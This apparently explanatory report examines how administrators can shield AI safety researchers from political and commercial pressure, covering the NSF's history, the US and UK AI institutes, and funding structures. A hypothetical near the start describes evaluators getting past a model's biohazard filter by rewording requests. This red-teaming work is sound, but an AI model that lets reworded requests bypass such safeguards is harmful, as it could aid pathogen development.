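# How administrators can protect AI safety researchers from political and commercial pressure and keep them accountable

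## What needs protecting, and who must answer to whom

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They work in AI companies, universities, charities and government bodies such as the US and UK AI institutes, and most depend on an employer or funder with a stake in their findings. Administrators (the directors, managers, board members and officials who hire, pay and supervise researchers) therefore have two conflicting jobs. They must prevent employers and funders with such a stake from deciding what researchers report, and they must hold researchers accountable for their spending, their conduct and the quality of their work.

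Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, counts at least four kinds of AI safety work: technical work on making systems pursue the goals their designers intend, tests for dangerous capabilities, engineering for reliability, and the design of institutions to govern the most advanced models. The tests, which researchers call evaluations, are especially likely to provoke opposition because the results often arrive shortly before the product is released.

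In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company is three weeks from launching a new model when its evaluators ask trained biologists to try to get the model's help growing a dangerous pathogen. The biologists get past the company's filter for such requests by rewording them. Fixing the filter would take two months. The finding may spare the public a disaster, but it also costs the company a season's sales, embarrasses the manager who promised the launch date, and gives a rival the market for a while.

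Companies have sometimes committed in advance to accept that kind of cost. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised not to train models above certain thresholds of dangerous capability without proven safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the categorical promise and cited competitive pressure, as Wallsten recounts. Under the revised policy, it would delay development only if it led the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Competition changed what a bad test result would oblige the company to do, but nothing in this episode suggests that anyone at Anthropic altered a result. Because Anthropic made the change openly, outsiders could criticise it.

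### The terms

*Shielding* means preventing outsiders or superiors from altering or delaying research findings, or punishing researchers for them, for political or commercial reasons. It does not protect researchers from punishment for inventing data, wasting a grant or bullying a colleague.

*Accountability* is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Publishing a detailed annual report does not make a laboratory accountable in this sense if nobody has the standing to question the report.

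*Political pressure* is the use of office, public money or threats by government actors to influence what researchers find, say or publish. *Commercial pressure* is influence from revenue, release dates, investors or competition. It doesn't require a threat, or often even a conversation, because an evaluator who knows that the launch is on Thursday already feels it.

*Administrative authority* is the right to decide on budgets, contracts, security, legal compliance and staffing procedures. *Scientific authority* is the right to decide on methods, the interpretation of evidence and a report's conclusions. Problems arise when one decision involves both. For example, a manager who refuses to pay for another round of tests is making a budget decision that also limits how strong the evidence can be.

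### Direction and interference

Somebody has to direct researchers, and a funder may legitimately decide what they study and how much they spend, and require them to obey the law. A superior interferes by changing or suppressing a finding, or by punishing the researchers who reached it.

It is seldom obvious whether an order is legitimate supervision or improper pressure, so it helps to ask whether the superior would have given the same order if the model had passed the test. A lawyer who removes customers' personal data from every report would have, but a manager who asks for "more validation" only when a report threatens a launch would not. An outsider can roughly check this by looking at when the superior gave the order, what reasons they recorded at the time, and how earlier reports with more welcome conclusions were treated.

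Security classification is a hard case. Suppose a government team finds that a model gives real help with attacks on power grids, and an official classifies the report. The order looks proper, since the details would help attackers and the law may require secrecy, but classification is also a convenient way to hide an embarrassment. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research as director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, addressed the same difficulty in his 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier* (reissued by the National Science Foundation, 2023). He wanted most of the secret wartime science released as soon as there was reason to think the enemy could no longer use it in that war. He argued that scientists abroad would eventually rediscover all of it, and that American security depended more on further advances than on keeping past ones secret. He proposed that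 a board with equal numbers of scientists and military men decide what to release.

For the power-grid report, an arrangement like Bush's would probably keep the steps of the attack secret but publish the conclusion that the model helps with such attacks. Whoever decides whether the model may be sold would still get the full version. An official who also classifies the conclusion, and cannot explain how it alone would help an attacker, is interfering rather than directing. So is one who classifies the alarming reports and publishes the reassuring ones.

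A changed research priority is harder still to judge. A minister might tell an institute to stop studying biased outputs and study cyberattacks instead. The researchers may think this foolish, but voters elect people to make such choices, and the order is legitimate direction as long as it applies to future work and leaves the institute free to publish what it has finished. It looks more like political pressure if it comes two weeks before an unwelcome paper or affects money already promised. NPR's *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has rescinded thousands of research grants that the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, had already approved. An official can call that a new priority, but a researcher halfway through a project can fairly reply that new priorities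 should apply to the next round of grants.

The test of the opposite result doesn't work when a funder guesses what a line of research will show and closes it before there is any finding to bury, because there is then no result to compare. Bush's answer was to make funding last for years, which was the first of his five principles for public support of science, and he wanted the new agency to be able to commit funds for five years or longer. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the funder still chooses which research to start.

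### Why the funder cannot simply check

Economists call it a principal-agent relationship when one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to do something the agent understands better. The principal worries that the agent will shirk or pursue its own ends. A homeowner can check a roofer's work the next time it rains, but a principal who pays for science often cannot judge the work even after it is done. Safety testing is an especially bad case because, when evaluators report that they found nothing dangerous, a minister or chief executive cannot tell whether the model is safe or the test was weak.

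The funder can then trust the researchers, or control them through proxies that a non-specialist can count. In *Restoring the Endless Frontier?*, the biologist J. Scott Turner argues that success at American universities came to mean research dollars, papers, students and citations, none of which tracks discovery very well, and that scientists responded by publishing repetitive or trivial results and following the crowd. His essay is a polemic, and its evidence is weak in places. For example, he reports that more than 80 per cent of early-career scientists with grants for high-risk research from one international programme had trouble or delays in publishing, but he gives no comparison with scientists on ordinary grants. The mechanism is still plausible, and it applies to AI safety research too, where an institute that counts completed evaluations will get many short ones.

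A third way is to put a body between science and politics. David Guston, an American scholar of science policy, called this a *boundary organisation*. It brings in people from both sides, along with professionals who mediate, and is accountable to each side separately. Politicians judge whether it gives them usable answers and spends properly, and scientists judge whether its methods are sound, so politicians do not have to judge the science themselves. Because the body needs the consent of both sides, neither can easily use it for its own ends. Its weakness is that either side can withdraw that consent.

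Creating the National Science Foundation took five years of argument. Turner describes it as "a sort of firewall" between decisions about research proposals and the money and direction that come from Congress and the President.

### The founding of the National Science Foundation

In his 1945 report to President Truman, Vannevar Bush wrote that "research will always suffer when put in competition with operations." He wanted a separate agency for basic research because operating departments have immediate goals and face constant pressure to show tangible results. Basic research may produce nothing for years, so it looks bad by that standard.

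He therefore proposed an agency with nine members, whom the President would select for their interest in the work and their capacity to promote it. None of them would be otherwise connected with the government. They would serve staggered four-year terms without pay, and they, not the President, would appoint the director. The agency would give grants to universities and institutes rather than run laboratories, and would let them choose their staff and decide the method and scope of the research.

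Bush's plan kept the foundation accountable to elected officials, though contemporaries and historians have seen it as an attempt to put science beyond the reach of politics. His fifth principle made the foundation responsible to the President and Congress and accepted the usual audits, budgets and reports, with some adjustment for the needs of research. JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace* recalls that he told Congress in 1947 that the foundation should be "fully responsible to the people". He accepted a chain of accountability that ran through a part-time board, while his opponents wanted a shorter one.

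Harley Kilgore, a senator from West Virginia, led them. He argued that public authority should not rest with scientists who did not answer directly to the President, and that the board should not choose the director, according to Wagner and Olds (2026), in *How Much Should Politics Influence Science, and Vice Versa?*. In line with his argument, a rival bill, S. 1850, would have had the President appoint an administrator with the Senate's consent, with a board of part-time experts serving as advisers. A U.S. Senate committee recommended the bill as a reconciliation of the views of scientists and public administration experts.

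The bill that reached Truman in the summer of 1947, S. 526, was much closer to Bush's plan and much more complicated. The Senate had passed it 79 to 8. It gave all the foundation's powers to 24 part-time members, who had to meet only once a year and would act through a nine-member executive committee, which had to meet six times a year. The committee would normally appoint the director. Below them were divisions with their own committees, and special commissions for particular fields.

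Truman refused to sign the National Science Foundation bill on 6 August 1947. His memorandum (Truman Library, 1947) is still about the best short statement of the case for political accountability in science. He wrote that the Constitution makes the President responsible for the execution of the laws, yet the foundation's director would be "insulated from the President by two layers of part time boards". He also objected that people who were essentially private citizens would control large sums and national policies. Most of the members would come from institutions that could apply for the grants, so they would be suspected of favouritism however honest they were. Truman accepted eminent part-time scientists as advisers, but he wanted the responsibility to lie with accountable full-time officers.

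Congress tried again, and Truman signed the new bill on 10 May 1950, according to the National Science Foundation's chronology. The *National Science Foundation Act of 1950* made the foundation an independent agency within the executive branch, consisting of a National Science Board and a director. The President would appoint the director and the 24 board members with the Senate's consent. The Act required him to choose the members "solely on the basis of established records of distinguished service", and they would serve staggered six-year terms, longer than any one presidential term. In his signing statement (Truman Library, 1950), Truman said he was satisfied that the measure met his earlier objections.

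| Plan | Who chooses the director | What the part-time board does |
|---|---|---|
| Bush's report, 1945 | The nine board members | Sets policy and supervises the director |
| S. 1850, the rival bill | The President, with the Senate's consent (the title is "administrator") | Advises |
| S. 526, which Truman vetoed in 1947 | The board's executive committee, or the full board if it prefers | Holds all the foundation's powers |
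| Act of 1950 | The President, with the Senate's consent | Exercises the foundation's authority, with the director as a member |

Truman won on the director, and the scientists kept a board with real powers. The structure did not address his point about conflicts of interest, since academics still filled many of the seats on the board, which approved awards to universities.

The strongest argument for the scientists' side is that if officials can steer results, the results stop being evidence and the officials lose the advice they were paying for. Wagner and Olds point to Soviet biology under Trofim Lysenko and German physics under the Nazis, where the institutes kept their names but stopped producing knowledge that anyone could trust. These cases are extreme, and we can learn little from them about an elected government that wants to choose a director.

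The strongest argument on the other side is that a group which spends public money and picks its own overseers will come to serve itself, even if its members are honest. Truman foresaw this in 1947. Turner describes modern research as a cartel of scientists, universities and funders organised around public money, which closely resembles what Truman feared, although Turner wants more freedom for scientists.

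Truman and Bush disagreed less than their quarrel suggests. Truman's complaint concerned appointments, spending and national policy, which fall mostly under administrative authority, and he did not ask for a say over methods or results anywhere in the memorandum. Bush cared most about methods and scope, and he conceded the audits. Their main disagreement was about the director, who can use administrative authority to influence the research itself.

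### The board from 1950 to late 2026

The board first met on 12 December 1950, in the White House. In 1968 the U.S. Congress wrote into law that the board "shall establish the policies of the Foundation". The board also oversaw the largest investments, such as telescopes and polar stations, and from 1972 it reported regularly on the state of American science. Board members stopped needing Senate confirmation in August 2012, when the Presidential Appointment Efficiency and Streamlining Act of 2011 became law.

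Sethuraman Panchanathan, the last Senate-confirmed director, resigned in April 2025 as the administration's grant terminations accelerated. On 24 April 2026, the White House dismissed all 22 sitting members of the board by email, with immediate effect. Trump had reappointed several of them in his first term. The White House at first gave no reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics blast Trump's purge of National Science Board* (2026).

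Within days, the White House justified the removals by citing *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision on officials who wield executive authority without Senate confirmation, and promised to work with Congress on the statute. The argument deserves serious consideration, because since August 2012 new members had gained power over public money without the Senate's consent, which is a modern form of Truman's objection. But Jeff Powell, a law professor at Duke University, told NPR that removing the members was the wrong remedy. If *Arthrex* applies, the problem is the powers attached to the seats, which removals do not change. Congress could have fixed it by restoring Senate confirmation.

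It is unclear whether the dismissals were interference, in the sense of changing, burying or punishing a finding. The board was due to meet the following week to finish a report on the state of American science. Wagner and Olds, who have both worked with or for the foundation, think the dismissals were political but offer no evidence that the report was the cause, and the timing alone is not enough to tell. Two Democratic members of the House, Ro Khanna and Haley Stevens, wrote to the foundation and the White House to ask for an explanation, according to IANS's *China gains edge as Trump sacks science board, Democrats warn* (2026). Roger Beachy, one of the dismissed members, feared that the next board would be partisan but told NPR that it was too early to know.

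Staggered terms restrain a President who waits for vacancies, but not one who dismisses every member at once, unless another rule limits dismissal. The Supreme Court has recently been unfriendly to such rules. In 2020, it struck down the protection against removal for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

No new members were publicly known by mid-November 2026. The other check in the 1950 compromise, the requirement that the Senate consent to the director, still had some force. In March, Trump had nominated James O'Neill, an investor and former health official. A Senate committee scheduled a vote on him without a hearing, and two Democratic senators protested in a letter, according to FedScoop's *Senate Democrats demand hearing for NSF director pick before committee vote*. On 18 November Bill Cassidy, the committee's Republican chairman, dropped the vote. FedScoop's *Senate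 panel drops vote on Trump's pick to head National Science Foundation* reports that Cassidy said O'Neill had not done enough to stand up for science as acting head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that he doubted "the independent judgement he would bring to NSF". The White House did not withdraw the nomination. Zhang (2026), in *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit*, reports that Brian Stone, the agency's acting director, plans to leave at the end of the year. If the Senate has not confirmed O'Neill by 1 January, the agency's leaders will work with the White House to find another acting director.

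## Finding where outside pressure enters

The White House emptied the National Science Board using only its power to dismiss members. Outsiders can put pressure on most research bodies in more than one way, and an administrator who wants to protect one should identify those ways before anyone uses them.

The simplest method is to list everything a research body needs from others to produce and publish a finding. A government body that tests AI models needs six things: a head, a name and mandate, a superior to report to, a budget, access to the models, and permission to publish. Each is an *entry point*, a place where someone outside the research can influence it without changing the data.

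The administrator then names the person who can change or withhold each thing in practice, even if the organisation chart names someone else. The administrator asks what rule that person would have to break, how long it would take, and who would find out. If the person could do it in an afternoon without breaking a rule or being noticed, outside pressure can enter there, even if whoever holds the position now behaves well.

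Past interventions are a good guide to how people will use an entry point, but much of what the public knows about them comes from anonymous officials, who may be well informed but may also be trying to win a dispute. Statements from named spokespeople are firmer evidence, as are facts that outsiders can check, such as the removal of a web page. The history of the main American testing body includes all three kinds of evidence.

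### Money and access at the US institute

That body began as the US AI Safety Institute and has since changed its name twice, so this report calls it the US institute. Reich (2025), a Stanford political philosopher who worked there from April 2024 until January 2025, describes its origins in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*. In 2023 the Biden administration got the leading AI companies to agree to let government testers examine their newest models before release, mainly to check whether they could help with weapons and cyberattacks. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute that autumn at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Elizabeth Kelly came from the White House to run it in February 2024.

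Congress had neither authorised nor funded it. Reich says the Commerce Department paid for it with "couch change" from its existing budget. He says one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, because Stanford was lending him.

By 2026 the institute had an appropriation of $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. The loan probably explains why published comparisons with the UK institute differ. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts it at about eight times but mentions only the $10 million appropriation. Both ratios imply a UK budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year.

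A body with a budget as small as the American one's is easy to steer, because any new task from above displaces other work. Some members of Congress have tried to raise that budget. One draft bill would authorise $100 million, but its sponsors have not introduced it, and a House rule limited a second bill to $20 million, according to Transformer.

Testers can access the models only if the companies consent. Reich thinks the companies agreed readily because they could then say that someone else was checking their work, and he knew of none that had left the arrangement by the time he left. That incentive is probably reliable while the results are mild, but a company that expects a damaging result has less reason to let the testers in, and no federal law requires it to.

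Moving testing from the federal government to a state does not solve this problem. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York launched a state testing centre at Binghamton University, to which more than 80 scientists will contribute. The White House cannot dismiss its director, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly.

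On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a House bill that would make access compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to open powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. This would close one entry point for outside pressure and might open another, since an intelligence agency rarely publishes what it learns.

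### A new name and a mandate without legal force

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. Lutnick did not need Congress's consent because Congress had never written the institute's name or tasks into law. The order looks like a legitimate way to direct the institute's future work.

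The renaming seems to have changed less than the critics feared. Two sources familiar with the institute told Transformer in the summer of 2026 that it was still testing models and doing research as it had under Biden. It had also kept Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety.

The second name change had even less to do with research. In October 2026 President Trump directed the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

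The lack of a legal mandate has done more harm than either new name. The institute manages the voluntary agreements with companies, tests foreign models and coordinates federal agencies on AI risk, among other tasks. Because no statute assigns it this work, officials can give the work to someone else or ignore the results without abolishing the institute. In June 2026 the government made Anthropic cut off foreign users from Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models, for nearly three weeks. The institute seems to have tested at least one of the models days earlier, and its head at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly briefed officials or received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that the decision nevertheless resulted from a contest among the president's advisers and some business leaders, and that the evaluations had little influence on it.

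In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. According to NDTV, the named participants included the Commerce Department but not the institute. Excluding a tester is easier than disputing its results, and it leaves no altered report for anyone to discover later.

### Three heads in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the institute's director in April 2026 and left after four days. The White House abruptly asked him to resign, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a similar explanation from the Washington Post, that the White House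 had realised Burns used to work for the company. Both explanations come from press reports, not an official statement.

In February the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic because the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

A director who has worked for a company whose models he will test raises a reasonable concern. The usual remedy is to keep him out of decisions about that company, and officials should raise the problem before appointing him. It also matters whether the White House would have objected to a director from a company it liked. Christiano's continued employment suggests that having worked at an AI company was not disqualifying in itself, although his post is less prominent. The available evidence suggests the removal was political, but it comes from anonymous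 sources.

Fall took over about a week after the Post's report. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, so he was hardly an outsider. His resignation became public on 20 July, three months after he took over. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk that he was leaving, but the administration did not say why, and there is no public evidence that anyone forced him out.

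Arvind Raman then became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman also runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that contains the institute. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, and NIST had announced his confirmation as its director only on 6 July (NIST, 2026). He was still doing both jobs in November.

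The arrangement avoided a vacancy and gave the institute a scientifically trained head whom the Senate had confirmed. But when the institute and its parent agency disagree, Raman represents both sides. Researchers who think NIST is pressuring them have no separate director to take their complaint to higher officials. An acting head may also reasonably leave difficult disputes for a permanent successor, and by November there was still no sign of one.

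### The reports stop

Until June 2026 the institute published assessments of what particular models could do, including two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, according to NDTV. Then Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other administration officials told it to stop publishing them while the government carried out a new executive order, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in the Hindustan Times. The order, which Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

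The same sources said that the White House had earlier made the institute take down an announcement about testing models from Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Transformer also reports that the Commerce Department removed the announcement in May without explanation, a change anyone could see. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, praised Cairncross and said that the whole administration was working closely together. In her published remarks, she neither confirmed nor denied that he told the institute to stop publishing.

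The motive is unclear. Fear of helping attackers is a decent reason to remove details from some reports, but it doesn't explain halting all of them, including those that compare models' general performance. A complete halt is at least even-handed, because it withholds reassuring reports along with alarming ones. But some officials saw it as a move by Cairncross and his allies to take over model evaluation from a rival office.

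The halt was supposed to last while the executive order took effect, but five months later the Associated Press found that the institute had not resumed publication. The missing reports are public record, but the account of the instruction behind them comes from anonymous sources. Neither the Journal nor the Associated Press reports that anyone altered a result, though critics told the Associated Press they feared this could happen.

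Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. Separately, in a better-documented letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators asked how the administration decides to restrict access to advanced models. They wanted an answer within 30 days, unclassified if possible, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. By then the White House had reportedly finished its voluntary testing framework but had not published it. Democrats were still pressing for it on 6 October, when Gold (2026) published *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. In a later appeal, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, a Democrat and a Republican ask the White House for a comprehensive approach to AI safety.

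An official can ignore a letter more easily than a subpoena. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so from January 2027 they will chair the committees that can subpoena documents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the Democrats' early plans, which concentrate on chip exports, AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and government surveillance. The missing reports may have to compete with these issues for the committees' attention.

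### An informal line to the White House

A *reporting line* is the chain of people a unit's head answers to, formally or informally. Formally, the head of the US institute answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary. Two news reports in October and November 2026 suggested that the actual chain had changed.

On 12 October the news website The Information, citing a White House official, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises the report. The three would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the institute. The White House and the Commerce Department could not immediately be reached for comment.

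On 8 November the Associated Press wrote that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who wanted anonymity to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. The two stories are consistent, but they do not fully corroborate each other, because outsiders cannot tell whether they share sources or describe the same arrangement.

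If the Commerce official is right about the invitation, Cairncross would have been acting as one of the institute's managers when he stopped the reports in June, with authority lent to him by Lutnick, and not as an official from another office. No public document settles which role he had. Staff who aren't sure who their superiors are will find it hard to distinguish a manager's order from outside interference, let alone refuse the interference.

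Researchers in the executive branch can properly answer to the White House. A published order placing the institute under Kratsios would even meet Truman's demand for a clear line of responsibility to the President, and Congress could then call Kratsios to explain himself. An informal arrangement lets the White House control the institute without taking responsibility, because it doesn't have to defend instructions that were never written down.

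### Whether closeness to the president helps

The Associated Press also reports that some people welcome the move because officials closer to Trump could win the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since the institute had already lost most of its influence while it was in the Commerce Department. The White House official who spoke to The Information attributed the change to poor coordination with that department.

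So far the benefits have not appeared. In October Trump formed a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists the three other leaders, who come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. None comes from the institute. In November the institute still had its $10 million and no permanent head.

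On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. They agreed that each company would form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* mentions no role for the institute, although somebody will need to judge whether the auditors the companies choose are any good.

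Two months is a short trial, but if Kratsios and Cairncross have co-managed the institute since April, the trial has lasted about eight months. In that time, the reports stopped and other officials decided what to do about Anthropic's models. The institute does have a role in the new testing framework, which one account quoted by Transformer calls "crucial". Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check how large the role is.

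Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, was less hopeful. He told the Associated Press he thinks Clayton's appointment treats model safety as a national security matter, to be settled in secret and by executive discretion. If he is right, the institute could gain money and importance inside the government while the public learns less from it.

### The UK institute

The UK AI Safety Institute has much the same legal footing as its American counterpart. Ministers created it in November 2023 without legislation, and companies give it access to their models voluntarily. The institute cannot stop a release or force companies to disclose anything, and no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament when a company refuses to cooperate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) sets out these facts in a comparison of six ways of governing AI.

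In February 2025 the UK government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and removed bias, discrimination and wider harms to society from its mandate. Rost counts two changes to the mandate in 15 months. Researchers there who wanted to study bias had no statute to appeal to, and neither did their American colleagues four months later.

Yet the UK institute has continued to publish work, including evaluation reports, a survey of trends in advanced AI, and Inspect, a testing platform that anybody can use. Transformer also reports that the institute has more than three times the staff of the US institute and routinely finds vulnerabilities that other agencies miss. When OpenAI and Anthropic published safety documents for their leading models in 2026, both listed several flaws that the UK institute had found but none that the US institute had found.

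Rost rates the institute's accountability as adequate, its resilience as strained, and its power to correct or halt an AI system as failing. These are his own judgements, and he says another analyst might rate borderline cases differently. The resilience rating matters most here, because if the institute lost political support, nothing would replace it.

Closeness to power has not silenced the institute, either. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. These links seem to carry the institute's advice into the rest of government, while press reports suggest that the American links have mostly carried instructions in the other direction. An administrator offered a role close to the centre of government should therefore ask whether it would give the government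 any say over what the researchers publish.

The UK record mainly shows that ministers have not wanted to stop publication, which is different from being unable to. They have had little reason to, because a British minister loses little when British testers find flaws in American products. The record is therefore weak evidence that goodwill is enough to protect researchers. A better test would be a report that embarrassed the government itself or endangered an investment that ministers were courting, and Rost's account contains no such case.

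Several things would discourage interference with the UK institute. Readers would notice if its reports stopped, other agencies rely on its work, and Inspect would remain available to the public even if the institute closed. A body without legal protection can build up these safeguards while its patrons are friendly, though none would stop a determined minister.

### Closing the entry points

Transformer argues that putting the US institute into statute would help insulate it from political influence. A statute would have stopped Lutnick from redefining the institute's mandate on his own. But it might not have protected Burns, since a statute did not protect the members of the National Science Board. And even if a statute authorised funding, the institute would not receive it until Congress appropriated the money. So each point where pressure enters needs its own safeguard, whatever the body's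 legal form.

Permission to publish is probably the first thing to secure, because published reports let outsiders notice when something else has gone wrong. Written instructions come next, because they need almost no resources and a head can start keeping a register of them without anyone's consent.

| Entry point | Who controls it | Early sign of misuse | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal of the head | The White House in practice, for the US institute | A dismissal without written reasons, or a long run of acting heads | A fixed term, written reasons to the legislature for any dismissal, and for-cause removal where courts allow it |
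| Name and mandate | The Commerce Secretary in the US, ministers in the UK | Other offices quietly take over the work | Tasks set out in statute, with changes that apply only to future work |
| Reporting line | The Commerce Secretary and, according to unnamed officials, two White House offices | Staff receive spoken instructions from people outside the formal chain | One named superior, and a register of instructions that auditors and legislators can read |
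| Budget | Congress, and the department that distributes the money | Money arrives late or shrinks after an unwelcome report | Funding for several years in a separate budget line, or an endowment |
| Access to AI models | The AI companies | A company delays or narrows access after a critical result | A legal duty to give access and, until there is one, a public list of refusals |
| Permission to publish | The institute's superiors, including White House officials since June 2026 | A "temporary" halt has no end date, or welcome reports come out faster than unwelcome ones | A deadline after which researchers may publish unless a named official objects in writing |

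## Choosing a legal form and sources of money

Most safeguards that would help the US and UK institutes require the consent of someone more powerful than the researchers, and an organisation's legal form largely determines who that is. AI safety researchers can work in at least six kinds of organisation. An administrator choosing between them should ask who can close the organisation, who appoints its head and who can cut its funding.

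| Form | Who can close it | Who appoints its head | Who can cut its money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in a ministry | The minister | The minister or a senior official | The minister and the legislature |
| Statutory body with for-cause removal | The legislature, by changing the law | Usually the head of government, often with the legislature's consent | The legislature |
| Government-funded contractor laboratory | The sponsoring agency, by ending the contract | The contractor, often with the agency's approval | The agency and the legislature |
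| University centre | The university | The university | Donors and grant-making bodies, though the university can also stop it raising money |
| Company team | The company's executives | The company's executives | The company's executives |
| Freestanding charity | Its own board | Its own board | Its donors, unless it has an endowment |

A *for-cause removal* rule lets a government dismiss an official only for stated faults, such as neglect of duty, and not for disagreement. On paper, this makes the statutory body the safest of the public forms. But American courts have narrowed such rules, and Wallsten cites recent changes at the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission as a sign that an agency's independence can be insecure. The rule also doesn't protect the budget, so a legislature that dislikes the findings can leave the body's head in office with little money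 to spend.

A contractor laboratory puts a private employer between the researchers and the government. A minister cannot dismiss the contractor's staff, but the government agency that hires the contractor still decides what work to order next. RAND, the research corporation that developed much of American nuclear strategy, became an independent non-profit in 1948. Wallsten cites a history in which Jean-Loup Samaan found that federal funding, the movement of staff in and out of government, and weaker ties to universities gradually undermined the model.

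A university centre benefits from its host's prestige but must follow its host's rules. Oxford, for example, froze the Future of Humanity Institute's fundraising and later closed the institute. A company team works most closely with the models, but the same executives hold all three powers over it.

The choice of legal form depends partly on the body's work. A body that must compel companies to open their models needs a statute, because a charity can only ask for access. A body that has to criticise both ministers and companies is probably better off as a charity. Wallsten distrusts government bodies because new ones are politically fragile and old ones become almost impossible to reform or close. He cites the US institute as an example of fragility but overstates when he describes it as dismantled, since it was still testing models in 2026.

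### When one funder pays most of the bill

A charity with its own board can still depend on one donor. Suppose a charity spends $12 million a year, gets 70 per cent of it from one foundation and holds $6 million in reserve. If the foundation stops giving, the charity is short by $8.4 million a year and the reserve lasts about 8.6 months. Few charities could replace such a large donor that quickly, so the director would have to plan redundancies almost at once. If four funders each gave $3 million instead, losing one would leave a gap of $3 million a year, and the reserve would last two years.

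Everyone at the charity can do this calculation, so a researcher whose finding might annoy the foundation knows what colleagues could lose. Wallsten thinks depending on one source of money is dangerous even when the funder means well. He sees this danger at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received more than $100 million up to 2025, mostly from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

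Adding funders helps only if they want different things, because several companies that dislike the same finding give a researcher little more protection than one. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Meta were among the founders of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and other groups together to agree on good practice. It has produced useful things, including a public database of AI incidents, but Wallsten calls it "a very well-funded conversation". He thinks any institution that needs the goodwill of the organisations it studies will drift towards consensus.

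An endowment removes the problem because funders provide the money in advance. The body invests a large sum and spends a small share of it each year. If the invented charity spent 4 per cent a year, it would need $300 million to cover its whole $12 million budget.

### Wallsten's proposal

In March 2026, Wallsten, an economist who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, proposed an endowed body of about this size to study whether and how to govern the development of advanced AI. It would have 26 permanent staff, including ten senior scholars and four postdoctoral researchers. Each year, 20 to 30 visitors would come for three to six months while keeping their jobs elsewhere. The full annual budget would be $11.62 million, including $4.8 million for research.

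Two or three AI companies and one or two foundations would pay to start the organization. Its spending would rise over about five years, while its leaders raised a $250 million endowment that the donors could never take back. Donors would have no board seats and no veto. Trustees would serve staggered terms, and the organization's conflict-of-interest rules would be public.

Wallsten designed each feature to avoid a failure he sees elsewhere. The institute would have its own board because ministries and universities change their priorities. It would have an endowment because companies that pay every year can stop paying. He would keep it out of Washington and Brussels, where he thinks every new employee would face pressure to cultivate officials. But distance offers partial protection at best. Federal money changed RAND even though it was founded in Santa Monica, across the country from Washington.

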